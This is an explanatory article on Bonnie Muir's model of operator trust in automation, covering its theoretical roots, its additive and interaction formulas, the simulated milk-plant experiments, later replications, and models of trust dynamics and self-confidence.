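# Muir's model of human trust in automation

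## What did Muir mean by trust in a machine?

Muir's model of human trust in automation is a theory of how people who supervise automatic equipment come to trust or distrust it. Bonnie Muir, a researcher in human factors (the study of how people work with technical systems), built it in the 1980s from two older theories of trust between people, one from sociology and one from the psychology of couples. She held that an operator's trust in an automatic controller has the same parts as trust in another person, and she expected it to develop in the same order.

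Muir sketched the framework in a 1987 paper, finished a thesis in 1989 and published the full theory in 1994. She and Neville Moray reported the experiments that tested it, on a simulated milk plant, in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). John Lee and Moray had already drawn on the framework for a study published in 1992, two years before the full theory appeared. Jieun Lee (2020) describes this in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, a thesis that reproduces much of Muir's framework.

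### The operator's choice

Muir's operator does what engineers call supervisory control. The plant mostly runs by itself. The operator starts it, watches it, adjusts it, and takes over by hand when something goes wrong or looks as if it might. The operator therefore always has a choice, such as whether to leave a pump on automatic or switch to manual and set the flow.

People sometimes rely on automation too much and sometimes too little. In their review of the field, *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit the equipment could have brought.

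Trust matters because few operators understand a controller well enough to work out whether it would do better than manual control. The equipment is too complex, and often no procedure covers the situations that matter most. Thomas Sheridan, an early theorist of supervisory control, had argued since the 1970s that trust might mediate people's dealings with automation just as it mediates their dealings with each other. Muir developed this idea. If low trust leads operators to switch a controller off, someone who can measure trust and knows what produces it can predict how operators will divide the work between themselves and the machine.

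Trust in this sense is an attitude or expectation, while the act of leaving the task to the machine is usually called reliance. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust a controller and still leave it off, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and risk also affect whether people use the machine, and Jieun Lee cites work from 1994 suggesting that they may have a larger effect than trust. So it is safer to read Muir as saying that trust guides the choice than that it determines it.

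### Two theories of trust between people

Muir drew on the sociologist Bernard Barber's book *The Logic and Limits of Trust* (1983) to define what trust consists of. Barber thought that people who trust expect up to three things. The most general is persistence, meaning that the natural and moral orders will carry on as before. The second is competence, meaning that someone will perform a role with technical skill. The third is responsibility, meaning that someone with a duty to put other people's interests first, such as a trustee, will do so.

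A patient facing surgery has all three expectations. She expects bodies to keep healing as they always have, and people in hospitals to keep trying to cure the sick. She expects the surgeon to be good at the operation. She also expects the surgeon to have recommended it because she needs it, not for the fee. A surgeon can meet either of these last two expectations without meeting the other.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann (2000) pointed out in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* that Barber's list sorts the contents of trust, and so the ways trust can end in disappointment, but does not explain how trust comes about. Luhmann also distinguished trust, in which a person could have chosen otherwise and takes the risk anyway, from confidence, in which the person never considers an alternative. A pedestrian who assumes that cars will stay on the road has confidence. By that test the manual switch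 matters a great deal, because an operator who could take over and does not is trusting the controller. Most of what Barber meant by persistence looks more like confidence, since people cannot choose whether to rely on the laws of physics.

Muir filled the gap with a theory of trust from psychology. In *Trust in close relationships* (1985), Rempel, Holmes and Zanna surveyed established couples and proposed three bases on which a person can trust a partner. Predictability concerns the partner's individual acts, such as whether he regularly comes home when he says he will. Dependability concerns whether he is someone who can be relied on, judged largely from occasions when there was something to lose. Faith goes beyond the partner's record, and is the feeling of security that he will still care and respond in circumstances the couple has never faced.

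On this account, the three bases also form a sequence. Early in a relationship, people have little to go on except what the other person does. Repeated acts then support a judgement about the other person's character, and people need that judgement before they can reasonably feel secure about an unknown future.

### Crossing the two

Barber's categories describe what a person expects. The couples theory describes the grounds for expecting it. Because these are different questions, Muir could lay one set of answers along the rows of a table and the other along the columns. Her 1994 version, which Jieun Lee reproduces, has fifteen cells, since Muir gave persistence separate rows for the physical, the biological and the moral order. Condensed to nine, its logic runs like this:

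| What the operator expects | Predictability: from single acts | Dependability: from a lasting disposition | Faith: about what has not happened yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | So far the world has run as usual and everyone has behaved decently | Regularity and decency are how things are | Things will stay that way |
| Competence | It has done the job the same way each time | It is a sound machine | It will stay sound in conditions nobody has tried |
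| Responsibility | Each time, it has served the interests it should | It is the kind of machine that serves them | It will go on serving them |

A controller that holds the flow of raw milk to a heater at whatever rate the operator sets illustrates the competence row. The operator learns that it is predictable by setting a rate, watching the pump settle at it, and seeing the same thing happen on the next twenty occasions. Dependability comes after enough of this, when the operator stops keeping track of each occasion and regards the controller as good equipment. Faith is the operator's expectation that the controller will cope with a situation nobody has seen it handle, such as a partly blocked pipe.

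The responsibility row is about whose interests the pump serves. Suppose the operator is responsible for the safety of the milk, and the controller could always raise output by pushing milk through before the heater has warmed it properly. If the controller has slowed the flow every time the heater fell behind, its behavior is predictable in this respect. The operator may conclude that its makers built it to put safety ahead of output, which is dependability applied to priorities. Faith would be the expectation that it will keep the same priority on a chaotic night its makers never imagined. The same machine can do well on one row and badly on the other. A controller that hits its output target perfectly by sending underheated milk down the line is highly competent, but the operator has every reason not to trust it.

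Muir distinguished levels of competence by combining Barber's notion of it with a classification by the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who separated skill-based behaviour (smooth routine control), rule-based behaviour (taking a set action in a given condition) and knowledge-based behaviour (working out a plan from an understanding of the system). A pump controller might hold a steady flow well and follow a rule for cutting it when the temperature drops, yet be unable to diagnose an unfamiliar fault. An operator can sensibly expect a lot of it at one level and very little at another.

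For Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, who studied couples, faith was an emotional security about being cared for. Muir kept the label "faith in motives" for her third column, but the competence cell beneath it contains only the expectation that the machine will continue to be dependable. Faith in a machine is therefore mostly how far a person's expectation goes beyond the evidence. This makes the idea usable for a pump, but narrower than the one she borrowed.

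### Trust as a sum

Muir's formal definition of 1994 combines the rows in one sentence. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) quote it in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* and also give the summary as an equation. Muir defines trust as the expectation, held by one member of a system, that the natural and moral orders will persist and that another member of the system will perform competently and meet its fiduciary responsibility. She adds that trust is related to objective measures of these properties but "not necessarily isomorphic with" them, so an operator's trust may not match the machine's real qualities. Her later advice on calibration, the matching of trust to what a machine can do, addresses this possible mismatch.

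As a sum:

Tᵢⱼ = Eᵢ(P) + Eᵢ(TCPⱼ) + Eᵢ(FRⱼ)

Here *i* is the person who trusts and *j* is the person or machine being trusted, so Tᵢⱼ is *i*'s trust in *j*. Eᵢ is an expectation held by *i*. P is the persistence of the natural and moral social orders, TCP is technically competent performance, and FR is fiduciary responsibility, in which Muir included intent, power and authority. P has no subscript *j* because it concerns the world at large. So if one operator trusts two pumps in the same plant to different degrees, the difference must come from competence or responsibility.

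Adding is the simplest way to combine the three expectations, but it lets high ratings on two of them make up for a zero on the third. In an invented example, an operator rates a controller out of 100 and gives it 90 for persistence, 90 for competence and 0 for responsibility. The ratings add up to 180, an average of 60, which is the same as for a mediocre controller rated 60 on all three. If the ratings are multiplied as fractions instead, the first controller gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0 = 0, while the mediocre one gets 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22.

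A pump that precisely sends cold milk down the line scores zero for serving the right ends. If trust is a sum, skill makes up for that zero, and raising the pump's competence from 90 to 100 lifts its average score from 60 to about 63. If trust is a product, it stays at zero however skilled the pump is. Most people's intuition about a skilled surgeon with bad motives is surely closer to the product.

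Weighting the expectations reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues note that the three expectations need not matter equally, and that each may need a weight suited to its context. If responsibility has a weight of 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each, the same invented ratings yield 18 out of 100. That score is low, but it is above zero and still rises as the machine gets better at doing the wrong thing.

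Muir saw that a plain sum might not be enough and proposed a more general form, a hypothetical regression with product terms. Writing P, C and R for the operator's expectations of persistence, competence and responsibility, it is:

T = B₀ + B₁P + B₂C + B₃R + B₄PC + B₅PR + B₆CR + B₇PCR

The B's are coefficients that a researcher would estimate from data. Trust is a weighted sum if the last four are zero, and a pure product if only B₇ is nonzero. The term B₆CR allows the effect of competence on trust to depend on responsibility. For instance, with a negative B₂ and a larger positive B₆, trust would fall as competence rises in a machine that serves the wrong ends, and would rise with competence in a machine that serves the right ones. This pattern may be the most realistic, and neither the sum nor the product can produce it from ratings between 0 and 100. However, the full model has eight coefficients,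 which is a lot to estimate from a handful of operators. Muir and Moray used plain sums in their experiments.

Multiplying the scores can also give a misleading result. If an operator scores the pump 0 for responsibility because pumps have no duties, the operator's overall trust comes out as 0, even if the pump works well. Whether that 0 reflects a betrayal of trust or a question that doesn't fit pumps depends on whether responsibility applies to machines at all.

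### Machines without motives

A serious objection is that trust between people is largely about motives, and a machine has none. Lee and See regard loyalty, benevolence and shared values as the most central elements of trust between people, and all three presuppose intentions, which automation lacks. On the face of it, Muir's responsibility row and a good part of her faith column have nothing to refer to.

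Later research on couples makes the loss look bigger. John Rempel's retrospective, *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, describes a study that followed couples over two years. Changes in trust depended less on how partners had behaved in a conflict than on the motives people were willing to read into that behaviour. If reading motives drives trust between people, a theory carried over to machines, which have no motives, might leave out the main source of trust.

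Lee and See reply that a machine embodies its designers' intentions because they designed it for a purpose. An operator can sensibly ask whether the pump controller puts safe milk ahead of output, and the question has a factual answer, which depends on what the designers wanted and whether they managed to build it in. Lee and See add that people tend to attribute intentions to machines anyway, especially ones with human features such as speech.

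This keeps responsibility in the model, but assigns it to people the operator may never meet. The operator can judge it only if someone has communicated what the controller is for. A machine can also fail to carry out a well-meant design, so the same category can include both good intentions and bad priorities. Muir and Moray seem to have seen these problems too, because they predicted before their experiments that competence would fit trust in machines better than responsibility would.

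An experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), which Lee and See describe, suggests that the analogy between people and machines holds only in part. Participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some knew they were handing it to an automatic controller, while others thought they were handing it to another operator but were actually using the same controller. How trustworthy participants thought they appeared to others affected their willingness to delegate only when they believed their partner was a person. Their trust in the partner was more closely tied to delegation when they knew it was a machine.

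One explanation is that people see responsibility as shared when they work with a human colleague but as theirs alone when they work with a machine. Trust between people runs both ways, and each person knows it, whereas a pump is unaffected by what its operator thinks of it. Muir's model has no term for how the other party sees the operator. This omission matters for trust between people, but apparently not for trust in machines.

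### The predicted order

Muir took both the categories of trust and their order from Rempel, Holmes and Zanna. She predicted that trust in an unfamiliar machine would rest first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith, as they had proposed for couples. Researchers can test this by asking operators, at several points as they gain experience, to rate the machine's predictability, its dependability, their faith in it and their overall trust. Predictability ratings should track overall trust most closely at first, followed by dependability ratings and finally faith ratings.

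Muir's guess that predictability comes first, then dependability, then faith is reasonable, because a new operator has seen only a few of the machine's actions and needs to see more before judging it as a whole. But Muir borrowed the order from the theory of trust in couples, where the evidence for it was thin. The 1985 survey supported the claim that the three components are distinct, but it questioned established couples, so it was a poor way to find out what comes first in a new relationship. Rempel now calls the study "seriously under-powered" and its results preliminary, and says there is still little research on how trust develops. When Muir and Moray tested the order on their simulated plant, they found the reverse, with faith first.

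## What did the pasteurisation plant experiments find?

In the 1980s, Muir and Moray ran two experiments in Canada with a simulated milk plant. The summary in *Trust in automation. Part II* gives the findings of both together. In the experiment that Jieun Lee later rebuilt and repeated, six male engineering students each ran nine versions of the plant. One version worked properly, and the other eight had a fault in the pump, its display or both.

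### Running the plant

Raw milk flows into a vat. A pump sends it to a heater, where steam warms it, and a three-way valve then sorts it by temperature. In Lee's version, milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat. Milk above 85 degrees has burned and goes to waste, while milk below 70 degrees returns to the first vat.

The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible and is scored on the share of milk leaving the first vat that ends up properly pasteurised. The operator also has to keep that vat at around 500 litres, because the plant shuts down if the vat runs dry.

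The heater has no automatic mode, so the operator sets the flow and temperature of the steam by hand. The operator can run the pump manually by typing in a target flow, or switch it to automatic. In automatic mode, the pump sets its target from the rate at which raw milk is arriving, which should keep the vat level steady. The pump and the heater affect each other. Faster milk needs more steam to reach the same temperature, so a pump that delivers the wrong flow also makes the heating harder.

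Muir and Moray's operators trained for seven sessions, had to score 80% before the experiment began, and could earn a bonus. Lee, who followed the original procedure, had trainees study a manual, practise running the pump by hand, learn to switch modes, practise on automatic, and then choose freely between the two. Each operator then did four runs on each version of the plant and filled in a questionnaire after every run. This produced 216 sets of ratings, but from only six people.

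### Faulty pumps and faulty displays

Muir and Moray varied how the pump responded to a request and, separately, how its display showed the flow. Each could be accurate, wrong by a constant proportion or wrong by a random amount. Crossing the three pump conditions with the three display conditions gives nine versions of the pump and display. This design separates the effect of a bad machine from the effect of bad information about the machine.

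Lee set the constant error at 10% too high and gave the random error a standard deviation of 2%. With those settings, a request for 20 litres a second has these results:

| Pump | Accurate display | Display reads 10% high | Display errs at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Flow 20, display 20 | Flow 20, display 22 | Flow 20, display near 20 but shifting |
| Delivers 10% too much | Flow 22, display 22 | Flow 22, display 24.2 | Flow 22, display near 22 but shifting |
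| Errs at random | Flow near 20, display matches it | Flow near 20, display 10% above it | Flow and display both near 20, shifting separately |

The constant error is large, but an operator who has noticed it can compensate. A request for 20 always produces 22, so requesting about 18.2 (20 divided by 1.1) produces 20.

The random error is much smaller. Two per cent of 20 is 0.4, so about two-thirds of the time the flow is between 19.6 and 20.4 litres a second, and it misses by more than 1 litre a second only about once in 80 requests. But the operator cannot know whether the next flow will be too high or too low, so correcting for the error in advance will not help.

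It is harder to tell a bad pump from a bad display. Suppose an operator asks for 20 litres a second and the display reads 22. The pump may be delivering too much, or the display may be reading high. The operator can't tell which from the display, but can from the level in the vat. If milk is arriving at 20 litres a second and the pump is moving 22, the vat loses 2 litres a second, or 500 litres in a little over four minutes. If only the display is wrong, the level stays the same. An operator who mistakes a bad display for a bad pump and asks for 18.2 will see the display read 20, as intended, while the vat slowly fills.

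### What the questionnaire measured

Operators answered each question by marking a 100-millimetre line that ran from "not at all" or "none at all" to "extremely high". They rated their overall trust in the pump, their trust in the accuracy of its response and of its display, and a set of qualities taken from Muir's theory. The wording of those questions, as Lee gives it, is some way from the theory:

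| Quality | Meaning in the theory | Question to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Technically skilled performance | Does the pump work properly and produce the flow requested? |
| Responsibility | Meeting a duty to put others' interests first | Does the pump do the task its designers intended and maintain the system's volume? |
| Predictability | Consistency of individual acts | Can you predict the pump from moment to moment? |
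| Dependability | A lasting disposition to be relied on | Can you count on the pump to do its job? |
| Faith | Confidence that goes beyond the evidence | Will the pump cope with other states of the system in the future? |

A further question, on reliability over time, asked whether the pump responded in the same way to similar circumstances on different occasions.

The biggest gap concerns responsibility. The questionnaire asked whether the pump was doing its part in the plant. This differs from competence, since a pump could deliver exactly the flow requested while the vat ran dry, but it has nothing to do with motives or whose interests come first. The faith question also left out motives, though it is close to the narrower idea of faith that Muir had already adopted for machines.

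The experiments included no question about persistence, which is understandable because nobody expected the laws of physics to change between runs. Competence was therefore the only one of Barber's three expectations that the experiments measured in roughly the sense he gave it.

Muir and Moray modelled overall trust as a sum of the ratings. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues give two versions of this sum, one with predictability, dependability and faith, and a longer one that adds competence, responsibility and reliability. Neither includes product terms, so the experiments did not test Muir's suggestion that the effect of one expectation might depend on another.

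### How faults changed trust

Because the experimenters chose which faults each operator met, the results on how faults affected trust are their best evidence of cause and effect. Operators trusted the pump most when it responded accurately, less when it had a constant error and least when it had a random one. The display conditions produced the same ranking. According to Lee, ratings were lowest when both the pump and the display erred at random.

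If Muir and Moray's errors were similar to the ones Lee used, the random error was much smaller than the constant one. In that case, operators trusted the pump less because it was unpredictable more than because it was inaccurate. The effect of experience fits this interpretation. Trust changed very little with experience overall, but it tended to grow over the four runs when the pump was accurate or had a constant error, and not when the error was random. People can learn to work with a pump that always delivers 10% too much, but practice doesn't help them predict a random error.

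Trust also fell at any sign of incompetence in the automation, including faults that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. The questions were about the pump, not the plant, so an operator who had to ask for 18.2 to get 20 had good reason to rate the pump down, even if every litre was properly pasteurised. The operators' scores averaged 97.3%, which suggests that they were making up for most of what went wrong. Muir and Moray found a small correlation between trust and score, but a plant manager who looked only at output could easily miss that the operators had stopped trusting a component.

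When operators lost trust in one function of an automatic component, they also trusted another function of the same component less, but the distrust did not spread much further. The pump, for example, had two functions, moving the milk and reporting its flow rate. Some of this spread may be reasonable. An operator who sets the pump to 20 and sees a reading of 22 knows that either the pump or the display is wrong, and it makes sense to doubt both until the vat level shows which one is.

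The distrust did not extend to the three-way valve, an independent automatic component of the same plant. Lee reports that the original study found no significant effect there. Nor did distrust carry over to other systems. This is good news for designers, because one bad component need not make operators distrust everything around it. It also makes the experiment easier to interpret, because the same six people worked through all nine versions of the plant. If a bad version had lowered trust in the next one, the order of the versions could have distorted the comparison.

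### Competence as the best predictor

To find out what trust in a pump consists of, Muir and Moray looked at which ratings best predicted overall trust. Competence was the best predictor, as they had expected. Lee reports that responsibility predicted trust better than competence in one of the nine versions of the plant, which had a constant pump error and a random display error.

This is weaker evidence than the effect of the faults, because nobody manipulated competence and responsibility separately. The experimenters introduced errors, and the operators' ratings of the two qualities tended to rise and fall together. A pump that does not produce the requested flow will usually also fail to maintain the vat's volume, so the same fault lowers both ratings. When two ratings overlap this much, a regression (a statistical method for predicting one quantity from others) gives little basis for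 deciding which matters more, and a small change in the data can reverse the result. Muir and Moray concluded that both contributed to trust.

The wording of the questions probably strengthened the link between competence and trust too. The competence questions were about whether the pump worked properly and produced the requested flow, which is very nearly what it means for a pump to be trustworthy. The result therefore supports the modest claim that people tend to trust a pump they judge to be good at pumping. It does not show that competence would outweigh responsibility in Barber's sense, because the operators never encountered a pump that worked skilfully towards the wrong end.

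### Use and monitoring

The results supported Muir's hope that trust would predict what operators do. Trust had a high positive correlation with use of the automation, and operators preferred to do the job by hand when they distrusted it. They also monitored the automation less the more they trusted it. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) likewise found that operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant checked untrusted controllers more often.

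Monitoring a trusted pump less leaves the operator free to look after the heater, but the operator is then less likely to be looking at the pump if it develops a fault.

However, these are only correlations. Trust may lead people to use the machine, but a fault may also lower trust and independently make manual control the better option. With a constant error of 10%, an automatic pump that takes its target from the incoming milk would deliver 10% too much and drain the vat, while an operator on manual could set a lower target to compensate. That operator would be right to switch to manual whether or not he trusted the pump. Use may also affect trust, since someone who rarely uses the automatic mode has few chances to learn that it works.

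The small amount of automatic control is another reason for caution. According to Lee's comparison, the pump was on automatic for only 11.67% of the time in the original experiment. Six operators would produce that average if one left the pump on automatic for 70% of the time and the other five never did. There is no reason to think this happened, but the average alone doesn't rule it out. A correlation that pools all the runs may partly reflect differences in how much people like automation, whereas Muir's theory is about one person switching modes as their trust rises and falls.

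Muir and Moray changed the machine, so they could show that faults affect trust, but not that trust by itself affects use. An experiment to test this effect directly would change people's trust while keeping the machine the same, for instance by giving two groups different descriptions of the same pump.

### Faith first

Muir and Moray tested Muir's predicted order of development by comparing ratings from different stages of the operators' experience. Lee, who followed their method, lists the stages as the first training session, the last training session and the final run on the plant with an accurate pump and an accurate display. At each stage, Muir and Moray examined which of three ratings (predictability, dependability or faith) best predicted overall trust. The order was the reverse of Muir's prediction, with faith the best predictor at the start, then dependability, and finally predictability.

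At the first stage, the operators who had the most faith that the pump would cope with future situations were also the ones who trusted it most. Whether they thought they could predict its behaviour was a weaker guide to their trust. By the end, predictability was the better guide. This does not mean that the operators began with a great deal of faith in the pump and lost it, because a rating can predict trust well whatever its average level, as long as the people who score high on it also score high on trust.

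Muir's prediction is sometimes reported as the experiments' finding. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, write that Muir and Moray "showed that predictability should be the best predictor" early on. This was Muir's prediction, but the operators' ratings did not bear it out.

Sample size matters more for the order of development than for any other result. The effect of a fault appears as a change within each operator and can be observed over many runs. The order of development depends on comparing operators with each other at a single moment, and if each gave one rating per stage, as in Lee's version, every comparison uses only six data points. If faith and overall trust had a correlation of 0.9 in such a group, which would be very high, the standard 95% confidence interval for the true correlation would run from about 0.33 to 0.99. Another rating with a correlation of 0.7 could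 easily be the better predictor in the wider population, and one operator with an unusual opinion could change which rating predicted overall trust best. To establish an order, the researchers needed to identify the best predictor correctly at three stages in a row.

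## Has the model held up in later studies?

The reversed order was a problem for Muir's theory, which built each basis of trust on the one before it. If faith comes first, it must be based on something other than the machine's past performance.

### Evidence in place of stages

Lee and See suggest that Muir's predictability, dependability and faith rest on different kinds of information. On their account, people judge a machine by its performance (what it does, and how well and consistently), its process (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and its purpose (why its designers built it). They developed these three bases from a 1992 proposal by John Lee and Moray. Predictability corresponds roughly to performance, dependability to process and faith to purpose.

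The three kinds of information can arrive in any order. Suppose a new operator reads in the manual that the pump is meant to keep the vat from running dry. Because she knows its purpose before seeing it move any milk, she may reasonably have faith that it will cope with unfamiliar conditions before she has any idea how steady its flow is from moment to moment.

This revision keeps Muir's three categories and explains why all of them matter. It drops the sequence, and with it the claim that trust in a machine develops the way trust in a partner does. It also changes what two of the categories mean. Muir's dependability was a disposition that an operator infers from many acts, whereas process is how the machine works, which an operator can learn from a diagram. Purpose includes the designers' intentions, which Muir had placed mostly under responsibility.

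Muir predicted a specific order, and that prediction failed. Lee and See's account is harder to refute because it can explain any order by supposing that the operators had the right information at the right time. A proper test would vary what people know about a machine and check whether the basis of their trust changes to match.

Jieun Lee studied the trust of 56 drivers in a simulated car that steered and controlled its own speed but sometimes handed control back. The drivers rated their trust after reading about the car, after a practice drive and after each of four further drives. Half of them had also read about the situations in which the car might hand back control, such as heavy fog or a broken sensor. Of the 56 drivers, 28 said they trusted the car when they had only read about it, and 46 did after the last drive.

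Dependability was the best predictor of trust after the reading, whichever description the drivers had received. Predictability improved the prediction of trust only among drivers given the fuller description. This fits Lee and See, since a driver who knows when the automation will stop working has more basis for predicting its behavior. But the result is slight, with only 28 people in each group. Lee's thesis also prints the same wording for faith and dependability. If the drivers really answered the same question twice, the study could not separate the two, though the repetition may only be a copying error in the table.

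In *Trust in robots*, Itoh (2021) reports a survey in which respondents rated their trust in five car makers and then in a fully self-driving car that each might build. None of them could have had any experience of these cars, but their trust in the maker helped to predict their trust in the car. Itoh concedes that this sounds obvious, but it shows that people have grounds for trusting a machine before it has a record, and Muir's sequence did not include such grounds.

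### The rebuilt plant

A more direct check was to repeat the milk plant experiment. Itoh asked Moray for the original program, but it no longer existed, so Itoh's team rebuilt the plant from the published description and from what Moray had told Itoh when they worked together about 20 years earlier. Jieun Lee ran the experiment for her thesis, and the team published it as *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021).

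Lee recruited twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. They trained for at least eight sessions and then followed the original procedure on all nine versions of the plant. Lee excluded the data from three students who let the vat run dry, which left nine operators, three more than Muir and Moray had.

Lee examined the order of development at Muir and Moray's three stages and at an earlier one, just after the operators first tried the automatic pump. The table shows how well each rating alone predicted overall trust, measured by R², the share of the variation in trust that the rating accounts for. An R² of 1 would be a perfect prediction.

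| Stage | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of the automatic pump | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| First training session | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Last training session | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Plant with accurate pump and display | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Dependability ranked first at every stage, so the result matches neither Muir's prediction nor the reverse order that she and Moray found. Itoh gives lower figures for dependability at the two training sessions, 0.82 and 0.75, but it still ranks first. The same nine people supplied the data for all four rows, so the rows don't independently confirm one another. Dependability's lead over predictability at the first training session is also too small to mean much in a group of nine.

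The effects of the faults only partly held up. Operators trusted the pump less when its display erred at random (an average rating of about 75 out of 100) than when the display was accurate (about 83). Errors in the pump itself did not significantly affect overall trust, although they had in the original study. Nine of the twelve students told Lee that they had noticed errors but could not say how the pump errors differed from the display errors.

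The plant's settings may explain this. Lee set the default flow at 20 litres a second, following sample values in the 1996 article, but a picture of the plant in the same article shows 80. A random error of 2% is 0.4 litres a second at the lower setting and 1.6 at the higher one. If Muir and Moray's operators worked at the higher flow, the errors would have been easier to see.

### Ratings that move together

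Muir and Moray had found that competence predicted trust better than responsibility did, but Lee found the opposite. Across all the runs, responsibility had an R² of 0.76 and competence 0.62, and responsibility was the better predictor in eight of the nine versions of the plant. The exception was the version with a constant pump error and a random display error. Oddly, this was also the only version in which Muir and Moray had found responsibility to be the better predictor.

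The difference between competence and responsibility is less decisive than these figures suggest, because operators who rated the pump high on one usually rated it high on the other (r = 0.79). The standard formula for two predictors, applied to this correlation and the two R² values, gives a combined R² of about 0.79. Adding responsibility to competence raises R² by about 0.17, while adding competence to responsibility raises it by only 0.03. Either rating could account for the remaining 0.59. Most of the ratings' power to predict trust therefore comes from something they share, perhaps a general impression that the pump is good or bad.

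In two versions of the plant, ratings of competence and responsibility had a correlation of 0.95 or higher, so the data can hardly distinguish the two. Predictability and dependability overlapped almost as much at two of the four stages. Lee ran separate regressions for the overlapping ratings, which avoids unstable estimates but can't show which quality the operators had in mind when they decided how far to trust the pump.

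There may still be a real reason for the switch from competence to responsibility. Competence was the better predictor for the three of Lee's operators who ran the pump only by hand, and responsibility was better for the three who used only automatic control. This makes sense because the competence question was about delivering the flow that the operator types in, which is the pump's job on manual, while the responsibility question was about keeping the vat level steady, which is its job on automatic. Muir and Moray's operators kept the pump on manual most of the time, so they may have been judging it at a different job. With three people in each group, though, this is only a suggestion.

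### Why the results differ

Lee favors familiarity as the explanation. Automatic machines were much less common when Muir ran her experiments, and people who have used them all their lives may start with a general sense of whether they can be relied on. Itoh offers a similar explanation. It is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in country, language, software and pay (Muir and Moray offered a bonus and Lee did not), so comparing them can't isolate the effect of thirty years. Itoh accepts that nobody can now establish whether the passage of time or the number of participants caused the different results.

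Itoh's team also ran the experiment at Old Dominion University in the United States and got nearly the same result, which makes it less likely that the result came from a cultural peculiarity of the Japanese students or a bad translation of the questions.

Lee's first group, which came from several academic subjects, may also have lacked the technical background of Muir and Moray's engineers. She therefore repeated the plant experiment with twelve engineering students, six of them women, and analysed data from ten. Dependability best predicted trust at three of the four stages, and faith did at the end of training. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, report two plant experiments, one of them with engineering students. Dependability was again the best predictor at the start, while predictability and faith became important later. Lee's thesis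 draws on a draft of that article, so both probably describe the same engineering experiment, which should be counted only once.

The original study had only six operators, so chance is the simplest explanation for the order it found. The later studies also had small samples, but their results are consistent about what predicts trust at the start, and they include a driving task as well as the plant. Overlapping groups of researchers ran all of them, so an independent test would be very useful.

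Even if dependability is the best predictor of trust, the reason may be the wording of the questionnaire. Operators rated how far they could count on the pump to do its job, and then how far they trusted it. In ordinary speech these mean nearly the same thing, so ratings of dependability would follow ratings of trust at every stage of experience, whatever had produced the trust. If so, the replications do undermine both proposed orders, but they do not show that trust grows out of dependability.

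Lee's operators had the pump on automatic control about 64% of the time, compared with about 12% in the original study. The standard deviation within most versions of the plant was about 46 percentage points, close to the maximum possible for such an average, which means that most operators used automatic control nearly always or nearly never. A few people with different habits could therefore have changed the average a lot.

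In interviews, operators said they had found the plant hard to run and expected better scores under automatic control. This suggests they had little confidence in their own skill, which would help explain why they used the automation but does little to explain why dependability predicted their trust.

Trust also predicted the use of automation less well than Muir had hoped. She and Moray had reported a high correlation between trust and use. In Lee's first plant study the correlation was 0.31, so trust accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the use of automatic control. Among the engineering students it was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. Some other influence must matter a great deal, and John Lee and Moray had identified a good candidate in the early 1990s.

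### Trust after a fault

Muir's formulas describe trust at one moment. John Lee and Moray studied how trust changes over time. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes their 1992 experiment, in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which could run on automatic or manual. The plant developed faults during some of the 60 trials, and participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial.

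Trust fell after a fault and came back over several trials. To describe this, Lee and Moray built what they called a trust transfer function, a time-series model that predicts trust on one trial partly from the trial before. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues give it as:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust on trial *t*. P is the plant's performance, measured as output divided by input, and F is the occurrence of a fault. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults. The three φ's set how much the previous trial affects current trust, and a(t) is random noise.

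φ₁ determines how much of a change in trust carries over to the next trial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault lowers the operator's trust by 2 points on the trial where it occurs, φ₁ is 0.6, φ₃ is zero, and performance stays the same. Even if the machine has no more faults, trust is still 1.2 points below its old level on the next trial, 0.72 points below on the second, and 0.43 points below on the third.

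If the fault continues, its effects accumulate. With the same numbers, trust is down by 2 points, then 3.2, then 3.92, and the loss approaches 5. But Jieun Lee writes that in the 1992 experiment, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared and partly recovered while the fault continued. Since each fault in the equation lowers trust for several trials, the recovery has to come from the performance term. As operators learn to work around the fault, output improves and trust rises, even though the machine is no better.

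The equation is more a description than an explanation. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that it gives no reason why the effects should simply add up, and that it needs measures of performance and faults specific to this plant. Unlike Muir's sum, however, it accounts for how two operators can trust the same machine differently today because one of them saw it fail yesterday.

### Trust and self-confidence

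Lee and Moray also proposed, in their 1992 article, that the choice between automatic and manual control depends on the operator's trust in the controller and confidence in running the plant by hand. They developed the idea in a 1994 article. An operator may switch a pump she trusts quite well to manual because she thinks she is better at the job, or leave one she distrusts on automatic because she is sure she would do worse.

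John Lee tested this in his 1992 dissertation. A time-series model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave a similar result. These percentages include the effect of the individual biases, which corresponded to people's general attitudes to automation, so some of the operators' choices reflected those attitudes as well as their trust in a particular controller.

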